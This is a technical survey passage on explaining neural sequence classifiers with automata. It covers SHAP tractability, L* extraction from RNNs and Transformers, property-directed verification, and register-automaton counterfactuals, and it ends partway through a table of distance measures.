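Shapley values also have a computational advantage. Their formula sums over 2^(n−1) sets, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proves that they can be computed exactly in polynomial time for weighted automata. Weighted automata have numbers on their transitions and include DFAs as a special case. The result requires the random words to come from a Markovian distribution, in which the probability of each letter depends only on its position and the letter before it.

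Their method treats each set S as a pattern, such as #b#a# for positions 2 and 4 of abbaa, where # stands for a free position. They build one weighted automaton that assigns each pattern its weight in the average, and a weighted transducer (an automaton that reads two sequences at once) that gives the probability of each word given the pattern. They then combine these with the classifier and multiply the transition matrices, which adds up the contributions of all words and patterns without listing any of them. The conditional probability was the hard part because it requires dividing by the probability of the pattern, and weighted automata can't in general divide.

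Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended this to other versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill the free positions:

- Conditional SHAP, the version above, draws words from the distribution given the fixed letters.
- Interventional SHAP draws the free letters without regard to the fixed ones.
- Baseline SHAP takes the free letters from a single reference word.

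For weighted automata, interventional and baseline SHAP take polynomial time even when the words come from a hidden Markov model, a richer kind of distribution in which unobserved states influence the letters. Conditional SHAP is intractable in that setting.

Computing interventional SHAP is NP-hard for recurrent neural networks with the common ReLU activation function, even if all letters are independent. The proof uses the fact that the Shapley values of a word add up to the network's output for that word minus the share of all words of that length that it accepts. Computing the values would therefore reveal whether the network accepts at least one word of that length, and deciding this is already NP-hard. Even baseline SHAP, the simplest version, is coNP-hard to compute for these networks. These results support the idea that automata are easier to explain than networks. Marzouk and de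 la Higuera say earlier work on extracting weighted automata had assumed this without a formal argument.

Shapley values depend on a distribution that the user has to choose, and a different choice can change the scores, whereas FFA needs no distribution. Marzouk and de la Higuera also acknowledge repeated disputes over whether the axioms behind SHAP capture what people want from an explanation. Shapley values also carry no guarantee, so a reader can't tell from the four values for abab that the two a's together are enough.

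### How long enumeration takes

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested how quickly their algorithm finds all explanations. They compared three versions, one that targets CXps, one that targets AXps, and one that targets AXps with a warm start. Each run had a limit of 600 seconds and, in the main experiments, each freed position held exactly one symbol. There were four sets of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Automata | Words to explain | Usually fastest |
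|---|---|---|---|
| Packet inspection | one, with 30,590 states | 4 to 2,557 symbols, average 156 | AXps with warm start |
| Random patterns | 64 | 100 to 1,000 symbols | AXps with warm start (accepted words) |
| DNA motifs | from 25 datasets | 810 sequences of 62 to 2,000 symbols, average 1,246 | AXps with warm start |
| Mazes | 861, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells | rejected paths | AXps |

The packet-inspection automaton is nondeterministic, so the polynomial bound for finding one explanation doesn't apply to it, but the algorithm still handled it. The warm start made a large difference here. Without it, targeting AXps was slower than targeting CXps.

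The random benchmark uses between one and ten generated patterns of 5 to 20 symbols, over alphabets of 2 to 10 symbols. Each automaton accepts every word that contains one of its patterns. Ten accepted and ten rejected words were explained for each automaton and length.

For the mazes, they made each cell a wall with probability 1/3, chose a path that reached the exit, and introduced one to five random changes that caused the automaton to reject it. Each maze had five such paths, for a total of 4,305. About 1,000 of them, nearly a quarter, reached the time limit. The warm start didn't help, presumably because one change is seldom enough to repair a path with several wrong steps. In the example with 13 steps, the smallest CXp has three positions.

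The automata had between 10 and 2,500 states, apart from the one for packet inspection. On average, a word had 50 AXps of 11 positions and 255 CXps of 15 positions, and about eight of the CXps consisted of a single position. Runs that finished took an average of 23.97 seconds when targeting CXps, 21.59 seconds when targeting AXps and 19.36 seconds with the warm start. These averages exclude runs that hit the limit, so they understate how long a typical user would wait, and the small differences between them are weak evidence of which version is best.

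The rejected words in the random benchmark show why some cases are hard. A long word that doesn't contain a short pattern has many separate places where a few changes would create the pattern, so it has many disjoint CXps and a vast number of AXps, as in the example with twenty a's. Among runs that reached the limit, the version that targets AXps had found 51,977 AXps and 540 CXps on average, while the version that targets CXps had found only 254 AXps and one CXp.

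The gap is large because a candidate that passes needs only one inclusion check, while one that fails also requires the program to extract an explanation of the other kind, which can take one more check per position. Targeting the more numerous kind therefore takes fewer checks. This also explains the results for mazes under the more permissive rules, where there are few AXps and a great many CXps. When a freed position could hold any non-empty string, the version that targets CXps did best, and the paths it finished had on average 6.3 AXps and 3,340 CXps.

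Cuartas Granada and colleagues conclude that their approach is scalable. That seems right for finding a single explanation and for many complete lists, but when a word has a quadrillion explanations, no improvement in the search can make it practical to list them all. For such words, one can settle for approximate scores, which the method in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) can return whenever it is stopped. The experiments did not test whether such scores help people.

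## Learning an automaton from an RNN or a Transformer

The explanation algorithms in the last three sections all need an automaton, so if the classifier is a neural network, an automaton must first be learned from it. Most researchers use Angluin's L* algorithm, with the network as the teacher. The network can answer L*'s membership queries but not its equivalence queries, and the main methods differ in how they handle equivalence queries. These methods date from 2018 to 2023, and later work mostly refines them or extends them to other networks and inputs.

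### A run of L* on "contains bb"

Suppose an RNN has learned to accept exactly the words that contain bb. L* records the network's labels in an observation table, where each row corresponds to a prefix and each column to a suffix. Each cell holds the network's label for the prefix followed by the suffix, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If two prefixes have identical rows, L* treats them as leading to the same state.

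L* starts with the empty word, ε, as its only prefix and its only suffix. To determine the transitions, it also extends the prefix by one letter, so it queries the network on ε, a and b. The network rejects all three, so one state is enough, and L* proposes an automaton that rejects every word.

A correct teacher would answer this equivalence query with a counterexample, such as bb. L* then adds bb and its first letter, b, to the beginnings and asks about the words one letter longer. The column "nothing added" shows the answers:

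| Beginning | Nothing added | b added |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 |
| bba | 1 | 1 |
| bbb | 1 | 1 |

The last column doesn't exist yet, so ε and b have the same row. But they can't be the same state, because appending b to each gives b, which the network rejects, and bb, which it accepts. The table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding a column for the ending b.

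The beginnings ε, b and bb now have three different rows, 00, 01 and 11, which become the states q0, q1 and q2. Each of the four rows below them matches one of these three, so no state is missing, and these four rows give the remaining transitions. For example, the letter a leads from q1 to q0 because the row for ba is 00.

The result is the three-state DFA from the first section. L* needed the network's labels for 11 words and made two equivalence queries, the second of which should get the answer "yes". L* proposes a smallest DFA that fits the answers so far, so each counterexample adds at least one state. If the smallest DFA for the language has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries.

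This also works on real networks. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, used L* on RNNs trained on regular languages. One of these was "contains 11", which is the running example with 1 in place of b. For this language, L* recovered the three-state DFA from both an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, another common type of RNN). The DFA agreed with each network on 100% of words of up to 15 letters.

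The result of the run depends heavily on the equivalence query. If the query had not returned bb or another counterexample, L* would have output the automaton that rejects everything.

### Why nobody can answer the equivalence query exactly

If the teacher were a DFA, two inclusion checks would determine whether it accepts the same language as the hypothesis. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that equivalence between an RNN and a DFA is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can decide it for every network.

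This result concerns idealised networks that calculate with unlimited precision. On a real computer, an RNN has finitely many state vectors, so the problem is decidable in principle. But a state vector of 50 numbers of 32 bits each has 2^1600 possible values, too many for a program to check.

If a network has learned to count without limit, no DFA matches it. A perfect teacher would therefore answer "no" to every equivalence query, and L* would never stop.

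Practical methods therefore search for a counterexample and stop at some point, and they differ in where they search. Any counterexample they find is certain to be genuine, because the network itself has labelled the word, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

### Refining a partition of the state space

The method that Weiss and colleagues first published in 2018 divides the network's internal state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a rough automaton. Omlin and Giles had done this in 1996 by cutting every dimension into equal intervals, which was feasible for networks with 8 numbers in their state vectors. With 50 numbers, cutting each dimension in two already gives 2^50 regions. When Weiss and colleagues tried equal intervals on their own networks, some of the resulting DFAs had about 100,000 states and still lacked many transitions.

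Their own method starts with a single region and splits it only when necessary. An equivalence query works like this:

1. Build the rough automaton step by step, using the first vector found in each region to determine the region's label and transitions.
2. Follow the same words through L*'s hypothesis and through the network.
3. If the network and the hypothesis label a word differently, return that word as a counterexample.
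4. If two words lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis, find an ending that distinguishes those two states. Add it to both words and ask the network for the labels. If the network contradicts the hypothesis, return the word in question. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.
5. If no conflict remains, answer "yes".

Suppose the hypothesis is the correct three-state automaton for "contains bb", but there is still only one region. The words a and b both lead to this region, while the hypothesis puts them in q0 and q1. The ending b distinguishes these states. The network rejects ab and accepts bb, as the hypothesis predicts, so the fault is in the partition. The program separates the vectors for a and b with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves a wide margin on both sides of its boundary.

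Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 180 RNNs trained on 30 random DFAs with five or ten states. In every setting where the networks scored 100% on their test data, the extracted DFAs agreed with them on all sampled words, including words of 1,000 letters. For the largest networks trained on ten-state DFAs, extraction took 12 to 16 seconds and about four counterexamples on average.

The method can stop too early, because a crude partition and a crude hypothesis may agree while both differ from the network. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues make the first split along ten dimensions at once and test some additional words before they accept a hypothesis. Without these precautions, most runs stopped at the first hypothesis L* produced, and average agreement with the network fell to between 55% and 75% in nearly every setting.

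Networks that have learned their language badly cause the opposite problem. Weiss and colleagues also trained RNNs on ten-state DFAs with ten letters, and these networks scored below 80% on their test data. For the smaller LSTMs, the extracted DFA averaged 116 states after 50 seconds and 810 after 1,000 seconds, but agreement on long words rose only from 85% to 90%.

Most of this time went into filling L*'s table, and little went into searching for counterexamples. L* does not account for noise, so it treats every irregularity in the network as part of the language. A network with irregular behaviour may have no small DFA that matches it, so the large DFA is not exactly a mistake.

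### Random sampling

Mayr and Yovine's method, also from 2018, draws random words and compares the network's labels with those of the hypothesis. It needs no access to the network's internal state and gives a statistical guarantee. If the hypothesis is wrong on a share ε of words, the probability that k independent draws all miss these words is (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.001 and k = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if the network and the hypothesis agree on 3,000 random words, one can be 95% confident that the hypothesis is wrong on less than 0.1% of words from that distribution. A run with several equivalence queries needs more words per query, as with LEXR's verifier.

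Random sampling is good enough for simple languages. The usual benchmark is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over the letters 0 and 1 whose DFAs have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven by drawing up to 1,000 words per query. This took about ten seconds per language, while partition refinement took less than one second.

It does much worse on balanced parentheses. Here the alphabet consists of the two parentheses and the letters a to z, and a word is correct if its parentheses match, as in a(a)ba. No DFA can recognise this language at every nesting depth, but L* can approximate it one depth at a time, provided it gets suitable counterexamples. The table shows the counterexamples from an LSTM and how long each took to find:

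| Counterexample | Partition refinement | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | )) in 1.4 s | )) in 1.5 s |
| 2 | (()) in 1.6 s | tg(gu()uh) in 57.5 s |
| 3 | ((())) in 3.1 s | ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew in 231.5 s |
| 4 | (((()))) in 3.1 s | none before the time limit |

After 400 seconds, partition refinement had produced a DFA that was correct up to depth 8 and agreed with the LSTM on 99.98% of the LSTM's training data. Random sampling had reached depth 3, with 94.19% agreement.

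The sampler tried at most 1,000 words of each length, but there are 28^4 = 614,656 four-letter words, and (()) is the only one with correctly nested parentheses inside other parentheses.

This is consistent with the statistical guarantee, which concerns uniformly random words rather than deeply nested ones. A DFA that doesn't model deep nesting still agrees with the network on nearly all random words, because nearly all of them are malformed words that both reject.

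Drawing test words from a better distribution helps, but can cause new problems. Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in texts with three kinds of brackets, and drew test words from its predictions. This sampling found the first counterexample in under a second, but the word was 57 symbols long, and L* was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out. With test words of at most ten symbols, L* built 23 hypotheses, but the last still accepted a badly bracketed word that the network rejected.

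### Conformance testing

Engineers have long faced a similar problem when they test whether a device behaves like the state machine in its specification. Conformance testing uses the state machine to choose the tests. When this method is applied to L*, each test word has three parts: a string that leads to some state of the hypothesis, a short middle string, and an ending that distinguishes between its states. The middle string may lead to a state that the hypothesis lacks, and the ending may then reveal the difference.

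Passing every test with a middle string of up to k + 1 letters proves equivalence, provided the network behaves like a DFA with at most k more states than the hypothesis. Nobody knows whether a network meets that condition. The number of tests also grows exponentially with k. With 28 letters and k = 3, there are more than 600,000 middle strings for each state, so testers usually run only a selection.

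Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, won the TAYSIR competition with a testing-based method of this kind. Entrants had to extract simple models from trained networks whose languages they didn't know. Besides L*, the winners used the KV algorithm, which adds states more gradually and so makes it easier to stop early. They also used the competition's validation words as tests. For the eleven networks that gave yes-or-no answers, they report the following:

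| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 | DFAs with 2 to 9 states |
| 6 | 18 states, with an error rate of 0.0002% |
| 1 | 200 states with an error rate of 0.12%, or 7,708 states with 0.075% |
| 9, 10 and 11 | not regular; learning stopped after 200 to 1,500 rounds, with error rates of 0.007% to 0.014% |
| 8 | no meaningful structure found |

The low error rates in this table don't show that the automata are equivalent to the networks. For example, a DFA with 8 states scored 100% for network 2, but stronger tests then led to one with 10 states.

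Network 6 is a harder case. Its 18-state DFA mislabels about two words in a million, but stronger tests found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language with some errors. If so, better testing makes the surrogate more faithful but less readable, and the analyst can't determine from testing alone when to stop. An analyst who wants to understand the general pattern should probably keep the 18-state DFA, while one who needs a guarantee about unusual inputs has reason to continue testing.

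### Errors in seemingly perfect networks

The search for counterexamples can be useful even if the final automaton is not. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, which consist of a name, the sign @, and a domain ending in .com, .net or .co. plus two letters. The network scored 100% on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds, extraction turned up three words that it wrongly accepts:

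- 25.net
- 5x.nem
- 2hs.net

None of these counterexamples contains an @, and 5x.nem also lacks a valid ending. Each took between 1.6 and 3.6 seconds to find. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from the valid address that Weiss and colleagues had supplied to start the extraction.

The automaton failed as a surrogate. After 178 seconds it had 134 states, and it agreed with the network on the training words only about as often as chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small DFA to represent.

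They also found an error in the GRU they had trained on balanced parentheses. It made no apparent mistakes on its more than 44,000 training words, but it accepted a deeply nested word whose parentheses didn't match. They describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent" and warn against relying on test scores.

These errors are real even if the automaton is inaccurate, because Weiss and colleagues checked each word on the network itself. But they could identify the errors only because they knew the intended language. In many applications nobody has an exact definition of that language, so a person would have to decide for each counterexample whether the network's label is wrong.

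### What replaces the state in a Transformer

Random sampling and conformance testing work unchanged on Transformers because they use only the labels. Partition refinement needs a state vector for every prefix of a word, but a Transformer doesn't pass one from symbol to symbol. Two papers from 2024 proposed different replacements.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* trains an RNN to imitate the Transformer, then applies Weiss and colleagues' method to the RNN. BERT, the Transformer in its main experiments, puts a special marker at the start of each input and computes the label from the final vector at that marker. The method trains the RNN to end up with nearly the same vector after reading the same word and to give the same label.

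The table shows each pair's percentage agreement for six of the paper's sixteen languages. About half of the words in each dataset belong to the language.

| Language | Transformer and language | RNN and Transformer | DFA and Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of abab | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No 000 (Tomita 4) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s (Tomita 3) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
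| Even numbers of 0s and of 1s (Tomita 5) | 53.1 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Parity | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |

The method works when the Transformer has learned its language. For eight of the sixteen languages, all three figures are 100%. When the Transformer had difficulty learning a language, the extracted automaton is much larger than necessary. For multiples of 3, three states are enough to track the remainder, but the extracted DFA has around 30.

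The paper interprets these large automata as evidence that Transformers memorise long patterns instead of learning the simple rule. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The DFA for multiples of 3 disagrees with the Transformer on nearly a third of the words, so much of its structure could come from the stand-in or from L*. The paper also says that RNNs, unlike Transformers, generally give simple automata. But Weiss and colleagues got automata with hundreds of states from RNNs that had learned badly, so poor learning seems to produce large automata in both architectures.

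The Parity result is odd because the RNN agrees with the Transformer no more often than chance, yet the DFA extracted from that RNN agrees with the Transformer on 99.6% of words. Perhaps the Transformer gave nearly every word the same label, which would score about 50% on balanced data, and L* stopped at a tiny automaton that also happened to give that label. If so, the high fidelity doesn't show how well the method works.

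Adriaensen and Maene consider the stand-in redundant and directly use the activations just before the layer that produces the label as the state vector. They also extract Moore machines, which are like DFAs except that each state can carry any label from a finite set, not only "accept" or "reject". The extra labels are useful because researchers often train Transformers on related tasks, such as naming the target automaton's current state or predicting which symbols may come next.

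They trained small one-layer Transformers on words of length 32, three for each of seven languages, and tested them on words of length 100. In 19 of the 21 runs, extraction returned exactly the target machine in 0.3 seconds or less. The other two runs reached the 30-second limit.

This count includes two runs for Parity (here, words with an odd number of 1s) in which the Transformers had not learned the language. On average they were correct only up to about the 17th position. Near the end of the long words, they were right 46% of the time and agreed with the extracted automata only 50% of the time. The search for counterexamples starts with the shortest words, on which these Transformers made no mistakes, so it found no counterexample to the Parity automaton. Extraction can therefore recover the intended automaton even when the network does not follow it on long inputs.

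Extraction can also diagnose a training problem. Adriaensen and Maene trained Transformers only on words in the language, as was common in earlier studies. For the language of words containing only 1s, the trained Transformer was wrong on all of the last ten positions in the test words. The extracted automaton agreed with the Transformer on all of these positions. It lacked the "garbage state", the rejecting state that the target automaton enters at the first 0 and never leaves. The training words never reach this state, so the Transformer had no opportunity to learn it.

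### Probabilities and language models

Many networks return probabilities instead of a yes or no. Weighted automata suit these networks better than DFAs because their transitions carry numbers. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian extracted weighted automata from RNNs by spectral learning in *Explaining black boxes on sequential data using weighted automata* (2018). Spectral learning needs only the network's outputs. It fills a table of beginnings and endings, much like that of L*, with the network's probabilities, then factorises the table as a matrix. The rank of the matrix determines the number of states. Weiss and colleagues later adapted L* itself to learn deterministic weighted automata. In TAYSIR's second track, Muškardin and colleagues avoided weights by sorting the probabilities into 10 to 200 intervals and learning Moore machines that output an interval. These machines had between 55 and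 1,412 states.

A language model, which gives a probability for each possible next symbol, can also serve as a classifier. Weiss and colleagues let it accept a word if every symbol in it, and then the end of the word, has a probability at or above a chosen threshold. They trained an LSTM on words with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In 400 seconds, extraction produced a series of DFAs, the last of which was correct for up to 20 a's. Changing the threshold changes the language and therefore the automaton.

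That network had an alphabet of two letters. L* extends each new beginning in its table by every symbol, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single new state would require at least 100,000 membership queries. To apply L* to a modern language model, one therefore has to group the model's inputs into a much smaller set of abstract symbols. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) considers what level of abstraction would allow extraction from RNNs trained on natural language. The abstraction also limits the explanations, since an automaton whose symbols are "noun" and "verb" can't show which noun mattered.

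### Hyperplanes and intervals

The extraction methods of 2025 and 2026 are still similar to the earlier ones, despite the progress in neural networks. Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep partition refinement but replace the support vector machine. To separate two vectors h1 and h2, their method cuts the region along the plane halfway between them, so that every other vector in the region is grouped with the closer of the two. This requires no training, only a subtraction and an average.

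They tested it on 27 languages, with an LSTM and a GRU for each and a limit of ten seconds. The extracted DFAs agreed 100% with 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. On 23 of the 27 LSTMs, the last refinement or counterexample came sooner than with support vector machines, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a second. The networks were small, with 16 numbers in the hidden state, and the test words had at most 15 letters, so the results don't show how well the method works on large networks or long inputs.

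Even when a network has learned a language well, extraction can be hard if the language needs a large DFA. This happened with the language of words whose fifth letter from the end is 1. Its smallest DFA has 2^5 = 32 states, by the argument given earlier for languages of this type. The LSTM had learned the language with 99% accuracy, but when time ran out the extracted DFA had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of words.

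*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to sequences of real numbers. The transitions of a lattice automaton carry intervals instead of letters, so the automaton might move from one state to another on any number from 0 to 10. (The next section covers register automata, which also read numbers.) The method uses no queries. It records what the RNN does on a set of sequences, arranges the recordings in a prefix tree, and then merges nodes that have the same label if the network's state vectors at those nodes point in similar directions.

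Slimi and colleagues adapted the seven Tomita grammars to numbers between −10 and 10. In their version of Tomita 4, for instance, a sequence must not contain three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata had one to four states and 100% fidelity to the networks in all seven cases. These figures replace those in the workshop version of the paper, which were affected by implementation errors.

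The perfect scores are less surprising given how simple the inputs are. The user has to divide the number range into classes in advance, and in these languages it only matters whether a number is negative. Splitting the range at zero therefore turns every sequence into a word over a two-letter alphabet. For real measurements, finding the right classes would be a large part of the problem. Slimi and colleagues can detect some bad choices. If two sequences fall into the same classes at every step but get different labels, the division is too coarse, and they try a finer one.

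### From an automaton to an explanation

Papers on extraction typically report how many states the automaton has, how often it agrees with the network and how long it took to learn. Few explain individual decisions. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* discusses how its method can explain a Transformer's behaviour, but does so by examining the sizes and diagrams of the automata.

The misclassified email addresses come closest to explanations of individual decisions. They show that the LSTM accepts 25.net, but not which of the string's six characters are responsible, or what change would make the network reject it. Given a faithful DFA, the algorithms from the earlier sections could determine both in a fraction of a second, but Weiss and colleagues never obtained one for that network.

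## Explanations produced for RNNs and Transformers

A few methods use a learned automaton to find sequences that show how the network behaves, then run the network on those sequences to confirm the behavior.

### Confirming an automaton's counterexamples

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for checking whether an RNN obeys a rule. The user writes the rule as a DFA that accepts every word the RNN is allowed to accept. For an RNN that recognises valid XML documents, the rule might be that every opening tag has a closing tag somewhere after it.

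L* proposes an automaton from the network's labels, and an inclusion check determines whether this automaton obeys the rule. If it doesn't, the check yields a forbidden word that the automaton accepts, and the program runs the network on that word:

- If the network also accepts the word, the program has found a real mistake and reports it.
- If the network rejects the word, the automaton is wrong, and L* uses the word as a counterexample to improve it.

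If the automaton obeys the rule, the program searches random words for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. It also returns any such word to L*. If it finds none, it reports that the network obeys the rule, up to a stated error.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on 30 RNNs and 138 rules, with a ten-minute limit per rule. They compared it with testing the network on random words, and with extracting a faithful automaton and then checking it.

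| Method | Average time | Rules with a mistake found | Average length of the mistake | Average network queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words only | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Combined loop | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found more mistakes than the loop, so the loop's advantages are speed and short words. A wrongly accepted word of 11 letters is much easier to learn from than one of 111. The extract-first method spent its time making the automaton faithful to the network, and its final automata averaged 319 states, against 26 for the loop. A crude automaton is apparently good enough for suggesting words to try, since each word is then checked on the network itself.

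The automaton also helps to generalise a mistake. One RNN wrongly accepted abcee, and in the automaton the letters abce formed a loop. Repeating the loop up to 100 times before the final e gave 100 words, all of which the RNN wrongly accepted. The program found repeatable mistakes of this kind for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

These words show that a network breaks a rule, but not why a particular input got its label. If the rule is instead that every sequence within a certain distance of the input gets the same label as the input, any sequence that breaks it is a counterfactual explanation. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences*, search for such sequences when the inputs consist of numbers. The account below follows their revised version of October 2026, which has a new title and new experiments.

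### Why a finite alphabet fails for numbers

Sorting numbers into bins and treating each bin as a letter works if the label depends only on the bins, as in Slimi and colleagues' tasks, but not if it depends on how the numbers compare with each other.

A DFA that reads binned numbers cannot exactly represent the rule "strictly increasing", because however fine the bins are, at least one contains two different numbers, say 1.2 and 1.7. The sequences 1.2, 1.7 and 1.7, 1.2 then become the same word, although only the first is increasing. Splitting the bin leaves the same problem for smaller differences. Prices in whole cents up to 100 dollars form a finite alphabet, but the DFA then needs a state for every possible last price, which means about 10,000 states with 10,000 transitions each.

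*A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM* (Gupta, Qureshi and Longo, 2024) applies binning to daily records of Italian power demand. An LSTM classified each day's 24 readings as coming from the colder or the warmer half of the year. The method sorts the readings into three, five or seven bins, groups the LSTM's state vectors into clusters, and uses the clusters as the states of a DFA. The best DFA agreed with the LSTM on 58.5% of the sequences, and one with three bins agreed on 47.6%. Both figures are close to chance for two labels, though the paper describes the fidelity as high.

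Clustering the LSTM's states into a few groups must have lost the information, rather than the binning, because the LSTM read the same binned sequences as the DFA and labelled up to 96.4% of the test days correctly, even with three bins. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finite alphabets, and the argument from "strictly increasing" is the better reason to want a different kind of automaton.

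### Register automata and a price pattern

A register automaton has finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each storing one number, initially 0. Every transition has a guard and an update. The guard compares the number just read with the registers and constants, for example "greater than r1". The update may copy the new number, a constant or another register's content into a register. The automaton is deterministic if at most one transition is possible at any time, and it rejects a sequence if no transition is possible.

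An automaton for "strictly increasing" needs only two states and one register. The first transition stores the first number. After that, the automaton stays in its second state as long as each new number is greater than the stored one, and the new number replaces the stored one each time.

Hong and colleagues illustrate register automata with a pattern that some traders look for, "higher highs and higher lows". A high is a price above both its neighbours, and a low is a price below both. The pattern holds if each high is above the previous high and each low is above the previous low. Their automaton has four states and three registers, which hold the last low (r1), the last high (r2) and the previous price (r3). They assume that the price falls first and that the first price is 0.

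Their example is the sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8. After the first price, the run goes as follows:

| Price | What the automaton detects | State | Last low | Last high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | the price is falling | q0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 was a low | q1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 was a high | q2 | −1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 was a low, above −1 | q3 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | the price is still rising | q3 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 was a high, above 5 | q2 | 3 | 9 |
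| 8 | 6 was a low, above 3 | q3 | 6 | 9 |

The automaton accepts. If only the last price may change, it continues to accept until that price falls to 3, the last low before it, so the nearest counterfactual replaces 8 with 3. (The automaton is slightly stricter than the definition in words, by which the final price can never be a low because no price follows it.)

This counterfactual shows that the signal has a margin of 5. Other sequences have almost no margin. In one of the paper's two examples from the S&P 500 in 2024, even a slight drop in the final price would end the uptrend.

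Because guards can only compare values, these automata can't express rules that need arithmetic, such as "the price fell by more than 5%". Hong and colleagues leave arithmetic guards for later work.

### The loop from samples to a confirmed change

The program works in rounds:

1. Collect 738 sequences, half with each label, using the network as the source of labels.
2. Search for a small register automaton that labels as many of them correctly as possible.
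3. Draw 600 fresh sequences and count how often automaton and network disagree.
4. For each sequence on which they agree, search for a nearby sequence that the automaton labels differently.
5. Run the network on each such sequence. If the network's label changes too, report the sequence as a confirmed witness and stop.
6. If the network's label doesn't change, the witness is spurious. Add it to the sample, along with the sequences from step 3 on which the two disagreed, and start the next round.

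The program accepts the automaton as a stable surrogate if there are at most 30 disagreements and step 4 finds nothing. It gives up after ten rounds.

For step 2, Hong and colleagues fix the number of states and registers and use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. Each step makes a random change to the automaton, such as new transitions out of one state or a different set of accepting states. The search keeps the change if the share of correctly labelled samples doesn't fall. If the share falls by d, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% at each step.

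Suppose a change makes the fit worse by ten of the 738 samples, so that d is about 0.0136. The program keeps such a change 99% of the time at T = 1, only 26% of the time at T = 0.01, and almost never at T = 0.001. After about 2,300 steps the temperature returns to 1, which gives the search another chance to leave a poor solution.

This search is not guaranteed to find the best automaton, but that matters less because any confidence in the result comes from steps 3 to 5.

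### Finding the nearest sequence

For a DFA, finding the nearest word with a different label is a shortest-path problem, and the search can try every letter at each step. When the input consists of numbers, there are infinitely many possible replacements. Hong and colleagues prove that it is enough to try 0, the numbers in the input, the constants in the automaton, one very large number and one very small number.

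The reason is that once the transitions of the changed sequence are fixed, the guards only require some numbers to be below, above or equal to others, and the cost of the change is a linear function of the new numbers. If a new number is not on the list, it can move slightly up or down, together with any other new numbers that must equal it, without violating a guard. Because the cost is linear, moving in at least one direction doesn't increase it, so the number can keep moving that way until it reaches one on the list. In the price example, this is how the search arrives at 3, one of the original prices.

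A strict guard can leave an input with no nearest counterfactual. If the automaton changes its label only below 3 and the input is 5, then 2.9 is 2.1 away and 2.99 is 2.01 away, but no number below 3 is exactly 2 away. The program then returns a counterfactual whose distance from the input is as close to 2 as the user likes. To keep track of such cases, the graph also records whether a number lies slightly above or below the one on the list.

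Each point in the graph combines a position in the input, a state of the automaton, the contents of the registers and the number currently under consideration. The length of each edge is the size of the corresponding change to the sequence, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path to a different label. For the eight prices and the four-state automaton, the list has ten numbers, which gives on the order of 8 × 4 × 10^4 = 320,000 points. A computer can handle this many, but each additional register multiplies the number by ten, so the method is only practical with a few registers.

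The changed sequence can be longer or shorter than the input. The program reads the input with one "head" and builds the changed sequence with another. If both heads must advance together, the two sequences have the same length. If the first head can advance alone, it can skip numbers in the input, and if the second can advance alone, it can insert new ones. The search has no limit on how many numbers it can insert, and so no limit on length.

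Many methods for numerical data can't handle sequences of varying length. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a program that alters a compressed version of a series, then decodes the result and checks its label on the classifier. This method needs no surrogate automaton, but every series has the same length.

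### Five ways to measure distance

Which sequence is nearest depends on the distance measure, and Hong and colleagues use five. The table gives all five distances between the input 1, 2, 3 and each of three changed sequences, none of which is strictly increasing. An infinite distance means the measure does not allow the change.

| Distance | What it measures | To 1, 2, 2 | To 1, 100, 3 | To 1, 2, 2, 3 |
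|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-letter | change in the last number, with all others fixed | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Hamming | how many numbers differ | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Manhattan | total size of the changes | 1 | 98 | infinite |
| Edit | insertions, deletions and replacements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
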